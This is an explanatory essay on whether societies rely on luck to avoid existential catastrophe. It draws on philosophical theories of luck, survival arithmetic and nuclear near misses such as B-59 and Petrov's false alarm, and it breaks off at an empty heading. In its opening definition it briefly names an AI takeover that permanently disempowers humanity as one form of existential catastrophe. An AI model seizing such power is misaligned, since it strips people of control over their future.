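# Reliance on luck in managing existential risk

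## What it means to survive by luck

Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in 2002, and *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) notes that this definition makes the category slightly wider than extinction. An artificial intelligence (AI) takeover that permanently disempowered people without killing them would count. A society relies on luck in managing such a risk when its survival depends partly on good outcomes that nobody has arranged. People who work on nuclear strategy, engineering, philosophy and, lately, AI disagree about whether relying on luck is ever reasonable, and about how anyone could tell how much a society relies on it.

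Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even. If he was anywhere near right, war could easily have broken out. But the political scientist Joseph Nye, in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), points out that Kennedy did not necessarily mean an unlimited war, and a limited one might fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

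### A driver at a red light

Most of the vocabulary fits a small case. A driver runs a red light and reaches the other side unharmed.

The traffic light is a barrier, something people deliberately put in place to stop a hazard from becoming a catastrophe. A barrier can be a device like the light, a rule like the law against ignoring it, or a trained response, such as other drivers' habit of looking before they pull out on green. Defence in depth means having several barriers in series, so that no single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. The junction may also have a safety margin, which is the gap between the load designers expect a system to face and the load at which it fails. If crossing traffic gets its green two seconds after the light turns red, and the engineers expect latecomers to be half a second late, the margin is a second and a half.

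Suppose this driver was four seconds late and a lorry passed just behind the car. That is a near miss, an event that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. How near it came depends on the conditional probability of catastrophe, which is the chance that this near miss would have ended in a crash, given what had already gone wrong. That chance might be one in two on a busy afternoon and one in a thousand at four in the morning. The driver arrives home unharmed in both cases and may well draw the same conclusion.

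It also matters why the lorry missed. If its driver saw the car and braked, a barrier worked, but if the lorry merely happened to be ten metres further back, no barrier was involved and the car's driver survived by luck. For catastrophes, luck can be usefully defined as the part played in a good outcome by factors that nobody put in place to produce it and that could easily have gone the other way. This definition involves a philosophical dispute that directly affects measurement.

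### Three accounts of luck

The survey of the subject in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* covers three main families of theory. Nicholas Rescher treats luck as improbability, weighted by what is at stake:

Luck = S × (1 − Prob[E])

Here S is the significance of the event E for the person concerned, and Prob[E] is the probability of E. An outcome worth 100 units involves 10 units of luck if it had a 90% chance of happening, and 50 units if it had a 50% chance. When humanity's survival is at stake, S is so large that even a very probable survival involves a good deal of luck.

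Other philosophers think that luck is lack of control. On the simplest version, an event is lucky for someone if it matters to them and is beyond their control. Sunrises are a problem for this view, since nobody controls them and nobody seems lucky to get one. Fernando Broncano-Berrocal responds by distinguishing two kinds of control. People have effective control over what they can competently bring about, and tracking control over what they monitor closely enough to act on in time, as a vigilant pilot does with a plane on autopilot. People have tracking control over sunrises because they watch them and plan around them.

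Duncan Pritchard's account of luck is modal, meaning that it depends on what could have happened. An event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of close possible worlds, which differ only slightly from the real one and share its relevant starting conditions. In 2005 Pritchard took "wide" to mean at least approaching half of them. He now measures luck by distance: the closer the worlds in which the event fails to happen, the luckier it was. His paper *The modal account of luck* defends the account against rivals, including those that define luck as lack of control. The missile crisis shows the account's appeal, because a small change, a faster meeting, could have led to fighting. According to George Ball, one of Kennedy's advisers, the advisers agreed years afterwards that if they had settled on a course within the first 48 hours, they would almost certainly have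 chosen a military response that forced the Soviets to answer in kind.

A revolver pulls the three accounts apart. Someone loads one of six chambers, spins the cylinder, pulls the trigger at their own head and lives. They had a five in six chance of living, so on Rescher's formula the luck is one sixth of the stake. On the control account the survival was lucky without qualification, because the player had no say in where the cylinder stopped. Measured by distance, it was also extremely lucky, since a slightly harder spin would have been fatal. (Counting worlds gives the opposite verdict, because the player lives in most of the close ones. Neil Levy repairs this by lowering the required proportion as the stakes rise, to which E. J. Coffman objects that everyone who steps off a plane then counts as lucky to be alive.)

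If the gun had 600 chambers instead of six, Rescher's figure would be a hundred times smaller. The player would have no more control than before, and a slightly different spin could still have landed on the loaded chamber.

The same disagreement would arise over a weapons system whose operators made false alarms a hundred times rarer but added nothing to stop one once it had begun. An investigator who thinks of luck as improbability would collect failure rates and report a large improvement. One who thinks of it as lack of control would trace which barriers worked and who operated them, and one who thinks of it as closeness would ask how small a difference would have produced the catastrophe. Both of these investigators would find little change.

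Closeness is also hard to measure. *On luck and modality* argues that how lucky an event was depends on which conditions one holds fixed across the alternatives, and that reasonable people often disagree about which to hold fixed. If we hold fixed that the lorry driver was alert, the car gets across safely in nearly every alternative, but if we let the driver's attention vary, many alternatives end in a crash. The working definition above has the same problem, because "could easily have gone the other way" is Pritchard's idea. The other half of the definition, about factors that nobody put in place, comes from the control theorists.

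### Risk as closeness

Pritchard has built a parallel account of risk. *Three conceptions of risk* describes the standard view, on which risk is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity. In *Risk*, Pritchard argues that this misses something and replaces probability with modal closeness. If two equally severe events have the same tiny probability, but one could easily happen while the other would require the world to be very different, he considers the first riskier. He gives the example of a compulsory lottery whose "winner" dies a gruesome death. Each player's chance of dying is minute, but a player would die if just a few coloured balls fell differently.

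The account gives a reason to care about barriers beyond their effect on the probability of disaster. A nuclear power station with one very reliable safety system and no backup may have a low probability of disaster, but a single failure would be enough to cause one. If a second system starts when the first fails, more has to go wrong, so disaster is further from happening as well as less likely.

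Critics question whether people can use this notion of risk to make decisions. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, imagine someone about to drill into a wall that may contain asbestos. If it does, the world in which it does is the actual one, so no world is closer and the risk is maximal. If it does not, the risk is lower. The person apparently has to know whether the wall contains asbestos before assessing the risk. Pritchard replies that the actual level of risk differs from a reasonable judgement of it on limited information, and that people can use the modal account to work out what to look for when making that judgement. His critics remain unconvinced. *Three conceptions of risk* holds that the account cannot handle uncertainty and change, which are ordinary features of decisions. Ebert (2026), in a conference talk also titled *Varieties of Risk*, again found it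 ill-suited to the purposes a notion of risk has to serve.

Pritchard's reply seems good enough for the drill, but it does not help with the comparisons over time that assessing existential risk requires. Multiplying one year's closeness by the next year's does not give the chance of surviving both. That calculation requires probabilities, whatever the best theory of the word "risk" turns out to be. Closeness remains useful for examining a single near miss.

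### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

A standard counterexample to the improbability account of luck has the same structure as the problem of long-term survival. Billions of mercenaries are hunting the galaxy's most wanted person, who fights so well that each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. One mercenary succeeds by a fluke. The death is obviously bad luck, but it was also very probable because there were so many attempts. Conversely, a run of good outcomes can be improbable even when each one is likely. Steven Hales distinguishes luck at a moment from luck over a series, and a society might need little luck to survive any given year but a great deal to survive three hundred of them.

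The quantity that matters is the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe in a given year, provided none has happened before. If h₁ is the rate in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%. The cryptographer Martin Hellman reports the corresponding 63% chance of disaster in a Stanford course handout (Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*). He also compares such rates to the risk of skydiving, equating 1% a year with about three jumps a day and 0.1% with about two a week.

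| Hazard rate | Survives 100 years | Survives 200 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives without limit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% a year | 37% | 13% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Constant 0.1% a year | 90% | 82% | 37% | 0% |
| 1% a year, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The society in the bottom row starts with ten times the annual risk of the one above it. After about two centuries the two are equally likely to have survived, and from then on the bottom society is more likely to have done so. Its risk is 1% a year for ten years, 0.5% for the next ten, 0.25% for the ten after that and so on, which adds up to the equivalent of twenty years at 1%. *Survival Strategies* (2008) calls this finite total the "years at risk" and uses it to show that indefinite survival is mathematically possible. Half of the total comes in the first decade, so delay does considerable harm.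 If the rate stays at 1% for ten extra years before the halving begins, the chance of surviving forever drops from 82% to about 74%.

In *Nuclear War*, an essay from the last years of the Cold War, Hellman made the pessimistic half of this argument by imagining Russian roulette with a 600-chambered revolver. Someone who plays once a day has a roughly 5% chance of dying in the first month and might last several years. A smaller constant risk would only postpone the death. Hellman counted every small war, false alert and stray missile as another pull of the trigger. He concluded that halving the arsenals would not help in the long run, and that only changing the thinking behind them would.

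Nye objects that coin flips and revolvers make a bad model because each trial is independent of the last, whereas people react to what has happened. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962. This is a sound objection to assuming a constant hazard rate, but multiplying the yearly survival probabilities remains valid however much one year influences the next, because each year's rate is already conditional on survival until then. Nye's article in The Strategist ends with a calculation by Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year and each later year's probability is 80% of the previous year's, the total probability for all time is 5%.

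So a society whose dependence on chance stays constant will eventually suffer a catastrophe, but it may avoid one if that dependence keeps falling. If the rate of risk drops from 1% to 0.1% and stays there, the society will probably last longer, but its chance of lasting forever is still zero. Toby Ord calls the condition in which risk is low and stays low existential security. Aird (2020), in *What is existential security?*, says that a society could meet this condition with a risk that keeps trending downwards or with one that is extremely low and roughly stable, but concedes that even a very low stable risk practically guarantees catastrophe given long enough. At a risk of one in a million a year, the chance of surviving a million years is again about 37%. In a passage that Aird quotes, Ord recommends getting this century's risk very low and then continuing to reduce it; he thinks zero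 is an impossible target.

A record without a catastrophe is compatible with many rates of catastrophe, so it doesn't show what the real rate is or whether it is falling. Only survivors can keep a record, and some writers claim that this biases our picture of past dangers, an effect known as the anthropic shadow.

### Four views

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do with it. Some hold that humanity has been lucky and must stop counting on it, among them Benoît Pelopidas, who defined nuclear luck in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020). Others see the same survival as a sign of control, and credit it to barriers and to careful people who did their jobs. A third group thinks that a plan may count on some luck in the form of favourable assumptions, which are things the plan needs to be true but its makers neither control nor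 think assured. Many engineers and regulators hold that chance is acceptable as long as the probability of disaster stays below a fixed numerical limit.

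## The view that humanity has been lucky and should stop counting on it

Many of the people who say that luck prevented a nuclear war once helped to manage nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense during the Cuban missile crisis, said forty years later in Morris's documentary *The Fog of War* that "at the end we lucked out". He thought that Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro were all rational and had still come close to destroying their own societies.

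McNamara's main evidence was how little Washington had known. During the crisis, the CIA believed no nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. In January 1992, at a meeting in Havana, he learned that 162 had been there, 90 of them tactical weapons. Castro told him he had known about them, had recommended that Khrushchev use them if the United States attacked, and had understood that Cuba would be totally destroyed.

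In an interview held by the National Security Archive, McNamara said he believed that if Khrushchev had not announced on Sunday 28 October that he was withdrawing the missiles from Cuba, most of Kennedy's advisers would have strongly urged air strikes on the Monday, probably followed by an invasion. He thought Kennedy would have resisted, but that an invasion would almost surely have meant nuclear war. He called this the best-managed geopolitical crisis since the Second World War, and saw no contradiction in also saying that events were slipping out of both leaders' control and that it was "just luck" that they acted in time.

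Six of Kennedy's officials, including McNamara, came to similar conclusions in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. They wrote that neither leader wanted a major escalation, and that the gravest risk was that events would carry the conflict beyond their control. The two leaders also had Castro to satisfy. According to the memoir *Robert S. McNamara* (2017), they agreed to remove the strategic weapons without consulting him, and he accepted this only with profound reluctance.

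Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state whom Kennedy consulted, had wanted to bomb the missile sites, a step that McNamara came to believe could have started the war. In a 1969 article in Esquire, Acheson attributed the success of Kennedy's blockade to "plain dumb luck". Two years later, he was calling Kennedy indecisive and ill-informed, according to the newspaper report *Kennedy was out of his depth*. Unlike McNamara, who thought that excellent management had also needed luck, Acheson thought that luck had made up for poor management.

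William Perry, who later became secretary of defense, spent the Cuban missile crisis in Washington analysing data on the missiles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Secretary William Perry Talks at Google*, he expected each day in the analysis centre to be his last day alive. The publisher's summary of his book *My Journey at the Nuclear Brink* says he credits luck as much as management for the avoidance of nuclear war, partly because American decision makers were sometimes wrong about the facts and some local commanders had the discretion to begin fighting.

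General Lee Butler, who commanded the American strategic nuclear forces in the early 1990s, extended the claim to the whole Cold War. In a 1999 speech, *General Lee Butler Addresses the Canadian Network Against Nuclear Weapons*, he credited "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention", and suspected that divine intervention had contributed the most. He had read the files on accidents, including missiles that blew up in their silos and threw out their warheads, and a bomber that collided with a tanker and scattered its weapons over the Spanish coast. Every month he rehearsed a conference in which the president would have at most 12 minutes to decide how to respond to an attack. While still in command, Butler acted on his conclusions by withdrawing his support for $40 billion of new weapons programmes and cutting the number of targets in the war plan by three quarters.

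One reason to trust this testimony is that the witnesses were giving up credit they could have claimed. Literary Hub's *What We Still Don't Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes how Kennedy and his close advisers leaked a heroic account to friendly journalists, who presented the administration's performance as a model of crisis management. McNamara could have gone on telling that story. However, he and Butler campaigned together against nuclear weapons, so they are not fully independent witnesses. They can also speak more reliably about what they did not know at the time than about what would have happened otherwise, because no participant could observe the war that an invasion might have started.

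McNamara drew a general lesson from the crisis: "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". This follows the same reasoning as the calculation of cumulative risk, and it also assumes that the yearly risk does not keep falling towards zero. He also thought that people could not learn from mistakes with nuclear weapons as they do in ordinary war, where a commander may make the same mistake two or three times and improve, because he said a single nuclear mistake would destroy nations.

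### Guterres and the end of New START

The best-known statement of the view comes from António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Guterres (2022), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Tenth Review Conference of the Parties*, told the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 August 2022: "We have been extraordinarily lucky so far. But luck is not a strategy." Earlier in the speech he had credited "a combination of commitment, judgment and luck" with avoiding nuclear conflict, so he was not attributing it to luck alone. He complained that the guardrails against escalation were weakening while the risks of proliferation grew. On that view, avoiding nuclear conflict depends more on luck each year, even if nobody decides that it should.

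One of those guardrails, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and it capped the warheads each side could deploy, according to Reuters' *UN chief calls New START expiration 'grave moment'* (2026). Guterres (2026), in *Statement by the Secretary-General*, pointed out that the two countries' strategic arsenals were without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. He credited decades of arms control with helping to prevent catastrophe and devastating miscalculation, and said the risk of a nuclear weapon being used was the highest in decades.

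By 29 September 2026 there was still no successor treaty, and Guterres was again asking Washington and Moscow to negotiate one. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for nuclear disarmament efforts* (2026) reports his warning that technological advances were raising the odds of mistake and miscalculation just as the safeguards were breaking down. Infobae's *La ONU pidió a EEUU y Rusia negociar un nuevo tratado nuclear* (2026) reports that he called this the most dangerous nuclear period since the end of the Cold War. It also describes a safeguard lapsing in Iran. Two weeks earlier Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had said that his inspectors had done no verification on the ground there for over six months.

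Guterres gave no figure for the risk, and the effect of New START's expiry is easy to overstate. A cap on warheads does not prevent false alarms. The treaty's inspections and data exchanges did reduce the risk of miscalculation, but they had lapsed before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The expiry in February ended the legal limit, which had given each side some assurance about the size of the other's future forces, so planners now have more reason to assume the worst.

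### Pelopidas on the limits of control

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist who coordinated the European research project NUCLEAR, complains that scholars have ignored luck, though policymakers and military leaders have long acknowledged it. In a 2020 article in International Theory, he tries to explain what luck consists of.

Pelopidas asks how the absence of unwanted nuclear explosions relates to the control practices meant to prevent them. Sometimes those practices work. But explosions can also be avoided independently of control, as when a false alarm happens to occur during a period of low tension. They can be avoided in spite of control, as when a signal meant to reassure an adversary frightens them but they hold back anyway. They can even be avoided because control failed, as when an officer disobeys an order that would have started a war, or a missile launched by mistake does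 not ignite. Anyone who counts only explosions will count all of these cases as successes for control.

Pelopidas objects to scholars who treat uncertainty as risk. In the usual distinction, which goes back to the economist Frank Knight, a risk has known odds, like a roulette wheel, while under uncertainty nobody knows the odds and perhaps nobody can list the outcomes. Once scholars assume that the danger is calculable, they treat control as a matter of lowering a probability, and every year without an explosion looks like evidence that the probability is low. They count a year that ended well because an officer disobeyed the same as a year in which every procedure worked.

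Pelopidas finds the idea of protean power partly useful. Peter Katzenstein and Lucia Seybert developed it to describe what people achieve by improvising when events are beyond anyone's control. The idea allows for the limits of control and of knowledge about catastrophe, but Pelopidas argues that it perpetuates a "survivability bias" that has marked scholarship so far. People can adapt to a surprise only if they survive it, and a nuclear war might leave no survivors.

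Pelopidas concludes from this that to claim nuclear weapons will remain under control is to make a bet. No archive can reveal the future, and many of the people who would suffer if the bet failed never agreed to it. Scholars who present the claim as knowledge are therefore misdescribing it, and he thinks they have a responsibility to stop.

That seems right, but calling something a bet does not show that it is a bad one. Relying on a promise that a disarmed world would stay disarmed is also a bet. Choosing between them still requires at least rough probabilities, because someone has to judge which is more likely to fail and how badly. The argument does show that we cannot credit control for the absence of explosions without looking at how each dangerous episode ended.

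Pelopidas (2017) argued in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence that nuclear weapons can be controlled is itself dangerous, and identified three failures to learn from past crises. He used unpublished French sources to study how France experienced and reinterpreted the Cuban crisis, because some sources of overconfidence are especially acute there. He also challenged the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. A leader who has never felt that fear and believes crises are manageable may be readier to enter one.

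The NUCLEAR project turned the argument into a method for studying cases. *The nuclear gamble*, a summary of the results on the European Commission's CORDIS site, says that the researchers drew on untapped archives and interviews around the world. They searched past incidents for factors beyond human control, such as technical failures and breaches of protocol, that averted a catastrophe. In outline, an investigator establishes which controls were in place, reconstructs how the incident ended, and checks whether the controls account for the ending. The case involved luck if the controls alone were not enough.

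The project concluded that the world has avoided unwanted nuclear explosions partly through luck, and that the lessons of the lucky cases have not been learned. The method can show that luck was necessary in a particular case, but not how likely a different outcome was. It also depends heavily on the quality of the records, as two famous Cold War episodes show.

### Submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, American destroyers in the Atlantic tried to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface by dropping practice depth charges, small explosives used as a signal. Their crews did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had described the signals to Moscow a few days earlier, but the submarine's officers apparently never received the message. The submarine's batteries were running down, the air was foul and very hot, and the crew had lost contact with Moscow.

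The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a signals intelligence team on board and whose recollections appeared in Russia in 2002. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then consulted his political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, controlled his anger and decided to surface.

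Many retellings describe a formal vote of three officers in which Arkhipov alone refused, but Orlov described a consultation and no vote. Other veterans of the flotilla have questioned whether Savitsky gave the order at all. At a conference in 1997, Arkhipov said the danger came later, after B-59 surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it and fired close by, and he thought a captain could easily have taken this for war and dived. The historian Serhii Plokhy adds in *Nuclear Folly* (2021) that Savitsky tried to go below, but a signalman who had got stuck with his searchlight delayed him long enough for Arkhipov to notice the Americans signalling an apology.

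The rules governing the torpedo are also uncertain. Savitsky formally needed Moscow's permission to fire it, but no lock prevented him from firing without it. Captains from the flotilla later remembered being told that they could use the weapon if an attack made a hole in the hull.

If Orlov is right about the order, the American signalling procedure made the situation worse. The Americans had designed it to bring a submarine to the surface without a battle, but the crew experienced it as an attack. In that case, the good outcome came about partly despite attempts at control. Arkhipov's presence was a matter of chance in that the navy had put him on B-59 to help direct the brigade, and the group's three other submarines, each with its own nuclear torpedo, sailed without him. If Orlov is wrong and Savitsky never came close to firing, the rule may simply have held.

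### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computers reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds, not the flare of rocket engines.

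Petrov later gave several reasons for his judgement, though he said he had been far from certain. He had learned to expect that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, since nobody would start a nuclear war with five. He distrusted the satellite system, which had only recently gone into service. The ground radars showed nothing, although missiles would still have been below their horizon at that stage. He also said that his colleagues, who did not share his civilian education, might have been quicker to follow the procedure.

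The evidence supports a weaker claim than the popular one in RealClearPublicAffairs' *Great American Stories* (2022), that Petrov saved the world by trusting his gut over "established procedures dictated by a machine." That story rests mainly on what Petrov and his former commander said after the Cold War. There is no serious dispute that the satellites gave a false alarm, but there is about what would have followed if Petrov had passed it on. The Russian mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that a decision to launch could not have rested on a single system and required confirmation from ground radars and other sources. The mission had an interest in saying so, but the Soviet system did include those radars, and within minutes they would have shown that no missiles were coming.

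The two cases look like this when the designed factors are set apart from the rest:

| Episode | What people had put in place against an unwanted launch | What nobody had arranged |
|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | A rule requiring Moscow's permission; an American signalling procedure, which may have increased the danger | Arkhipov's being on this submarine and not another; the delay at the hatch, if it happened |
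| Petrov, 1983 | A human officer between the satellites and the high command; ground radars as a separate check | A false signal of five missiles, which looked implausible, and not of several hundred; a sceptical officer on duty that night |

The right-hand column alone shows that luck helped. If the reflections had produced a few hundred phantom missiles, Petrov would have lost his best reason to doubt the warning. How much luck helped depends on the left-hand column, and the record doesn't settle that in either case.

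Petrov's judgement is hard to classify as either luck or control. The Soviet military had stationed an officer there to assess the data, so a correct assessment looks like a safeguard working. But his training and instructions favoured passing the alarm on, and nobody had selected him for the qualities that made him hesitate. Much of the disagreement over whether the nuclear record shows luck or control is about cases like this one. The United States had other false alarms in 1979 and 1980, and the NATO exercise Able Archer worried Moscow only weeks after Petrov's shift.

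### Why organisations keep having near misses

A few strange incidents would not show much on their own, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that nuclear organisations can be expected to keep having them. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, which says that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, with little slack in which to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they arise from the way the system is built, however rare they are.

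Sagan tested Perrow's theory against the more hopeful high reliability theory. Its proponents had studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and argued that a hazardous system can be run very safely if its leaders put safety first, build in redundancy, train people constantly and learn from mistakes. American nuclear forces were a hard test for Perrow's theory because they had plenty of money and strict discipline, and none of their weapons had ever exploded by accident.

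The archives contained many more close calls than that record suggested. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm ordering nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during the Cuban missile crisis, so they assumed war had started. Duluth then reported the mistake, and a man drove a car onto the runway with its lights flashing to stop the aircraft.

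The planes stayed on the ground because someone improvised by driving a car onto the runway. The system's designers had not planned for that, or for a bear in Minnesota to start a scramble in Wisconsin. Normal accident theory connects to luck because, if a system can fail in ways nobody foresaw, its planned barriers will sometimes be in the wrong place, and the outcome will depend on whatever else happens to be there.

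Sagan also argued that adding barriers can create new dangers. From 1961 the Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling near Thule in Greenland, where the United States had a radar to detect Soviet missiles. If contact with the radar was lost, the crew could say whether an attack or a fault was to blame. In January 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the plane had destroyed the radar, or one of its bombs had detonated fully, commanders in the United States would have seen much the same signs as in a surprise attack, so the flights meant to guard against a false alarm could have caused one.

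He also thought learning was weaker than the optimists supposed. Officers who report a near miss may be punished for it, and secrecy stops one unit from hearing what happened to another. These pressures persist even when leaders sincerely want safety.

The main weakness in Sagan's case, as high reliability theorists point out, is that none of these incidents ended in an accidental war or nuclear explosion. Under normal accident theory, such an event will happen eventually, but the theory doesn't specify when, so decades of survival hardly count against it. Sagan's evidence better supports the conclusion that the barriers worked less well than their owners believed. That conclusion is more modest than the claim that an accident is inevitable, but it is enough to argue that humanity should stop counting on luck.

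### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

All the luck described so far concerns what people did with weapons that already existed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argues that humanity was also lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult and expensive to produce that in practice only states can do it, and nobody knew in advance that this would be the case.

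Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting them back. Humanity has drawn many beneficial balls and some mixed ones, but so far no black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom gives the example of "easy nukes". He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had gone on to discover that anyone could set one off with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If Szilard had kept quiet, other physicists would soon have found the same thing. If he had warned people, the warning would have drawn attention to the secret. Once the method was out, the few people in every million willing to destroy a city could have done it in a kitchen.

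This is a different kind of luck from Arkhipov's. Nuclear weapons could not easily have turned out otherwise, because the physics is the same in every possible world close to ours. There was therefore no luck on Pritchard's account or on the working definition used for catastrophes, but there was a great deal on the control account, since nobody had any say in the matter. Bostrom's point is that scientists had no good grounds for ruling out an easy method before they did the research, and they went ahead without a plan for what to do if they found one.

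Nobody can tell from the urn metaphor how many black balls remain, and Bostrom does not claim to know that there are any. But his example shows how much existing controls depend on physical facts that nobody chose. Inspectors can watch for a secret weapons programme because enrichment plants and reactors are large, costly and few. If a bomb could have been made from glass, metal and a battery, Grossi's agency would have had no such facilities to inspect.

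## The view that survival shows control rather than luck

Several states have built nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. Some strategists and historians credit the people and procedures in charge of the weapons. Donald Rumsfeld, twice the American secretary of defense, gave a popular version of this view when he said "The Cold War wasn't won through fate or luck" and attributed the victory to resolve and courage. Hatfield (2013), in *Luck in war*, compares this with McNamara's remark about lucking out and sides with McNamara. Many people combine the two views. Nunn and Moniz, a former senator and a former energy secretary who chaired the Nuclear Threat Initiative, credit prudent leadership, military professionalism, good luck and divine providence.

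Resolve is a poor explanation for the absence of nuclear war, because a crisis between two resolute sides is especially likely to escalate. The serious case for control depends on caution and on how far the famous incidents were from disaster.

### Thirty-seven alleged close calls

The French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 episodes that others had treated as close calls with nuclear catastrophe, 25 of them alleged crises and 12 technical incidents. He judged that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons had been responsible, prudent and careful, and that luck was the wrong explanation for why catastrophe had been avoided.

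It makes sense to separate crises from technical incidents because different things have to go wrong in each before a nuclear weapon is used. In a crisis, a leader has to decide that using one is better than the alternatives, and a threat or a raised alert level doesn't show that anyone was near that decision. In a technical incident, an error has to get past everyone who might notice it, and then a leader has to act on it, so the number of alarms doesn't measure how many came close to causing a nuclear strike.

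Other writers also suspect that the usual lists are too long. The historian Francis Gavin (2020) writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. In a study of forecasting, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts only a handful of crises since 1945 in which nuclear use was "even remotely plausible", too few for forecasters to calibrate their estimates.

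Chatham House, a research institute in London, examined declassified documents, testimony and interviews for a report and concluded that the world had been lucky. A later Chatham House paper (2022) acknowledges much debate over what counts as a near miss and whether particular cases were close calls.

One problem is that Tertrais's scale uses words, and "not-so-close" could describe very different probabilities. If each of the 37 episodes had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 31%. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, the total would be about 0.004%. Someone could therefore accept his whole ranking and still think humanity had run a serious risk.

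### Why fear makes leaders careful

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known reason to expect caution. He argued that leaders start conventional wars because they can hope to win with bearable losses, and if they are wrong, they usually don't lose everything. The prospect of nuclear retaliation removes that hope. Believing that retaliation is possible is enough to deter an attacker, since a few surviving warheads would do more damage than any conquest could be worth. Leaders therefore don't have to be wise or good at estimating odds. By 1990 Waltz was writing that the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states approaches zero.

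Waltz's argument is part of a wider theory called the nuclear revolution. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) reports that the theory's advocates believe nuclear weapons suppress the temptation to escalate at every level of a crisis, but that scholars disagree about the logic of such crises. The American think tank Defense Priorities describes the theory as a paradox in which nuclear war is always possible but highly unlikely because people expect it to be so terrible.

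If this is right, fear is a barrier, because states build retaliatory forces to produce it. It should also work on successive leaders, whatever their temperament. But Waltz's argument explains the absence of deliberate war much better than the absence of accidents. Fear has no effect on a faulty circuit, and it may push a leader who believes that missiles are on their way to fire his own quickly, before he loses them.

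Soviet leaders may have felt less of that pressure than Americans supposed. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that a high-level commission in the second half of the 1960s recommended absorbing an attack and then retaliating. The military expected to lose many of its land-based launchers but thought the rest would be enough. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that plans this way can wait to see whether an alarm is real.

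The launch procedure also delayed any Soviet response to a warning. Podvig explains that in peacetime the Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order. After a validated warning, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call that probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch any missiles. The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and even then the leaders could choose not to respond. The system's designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

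This is defence in depth, and it seriously weakens the claim that Petrov alone prevented a war. However, a design target is not a measured failure rate, and the procedure didn't cover every weapon. Naval crews, including B-59's, had custody of their nuclear torpedoes at sea. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has also explicitly allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons when it receives reliable data about a missile launch, before anything has exploded. Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably survived, and that the statement may be meant to keep an attacker guessing.

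### Organisations that expect mistakes

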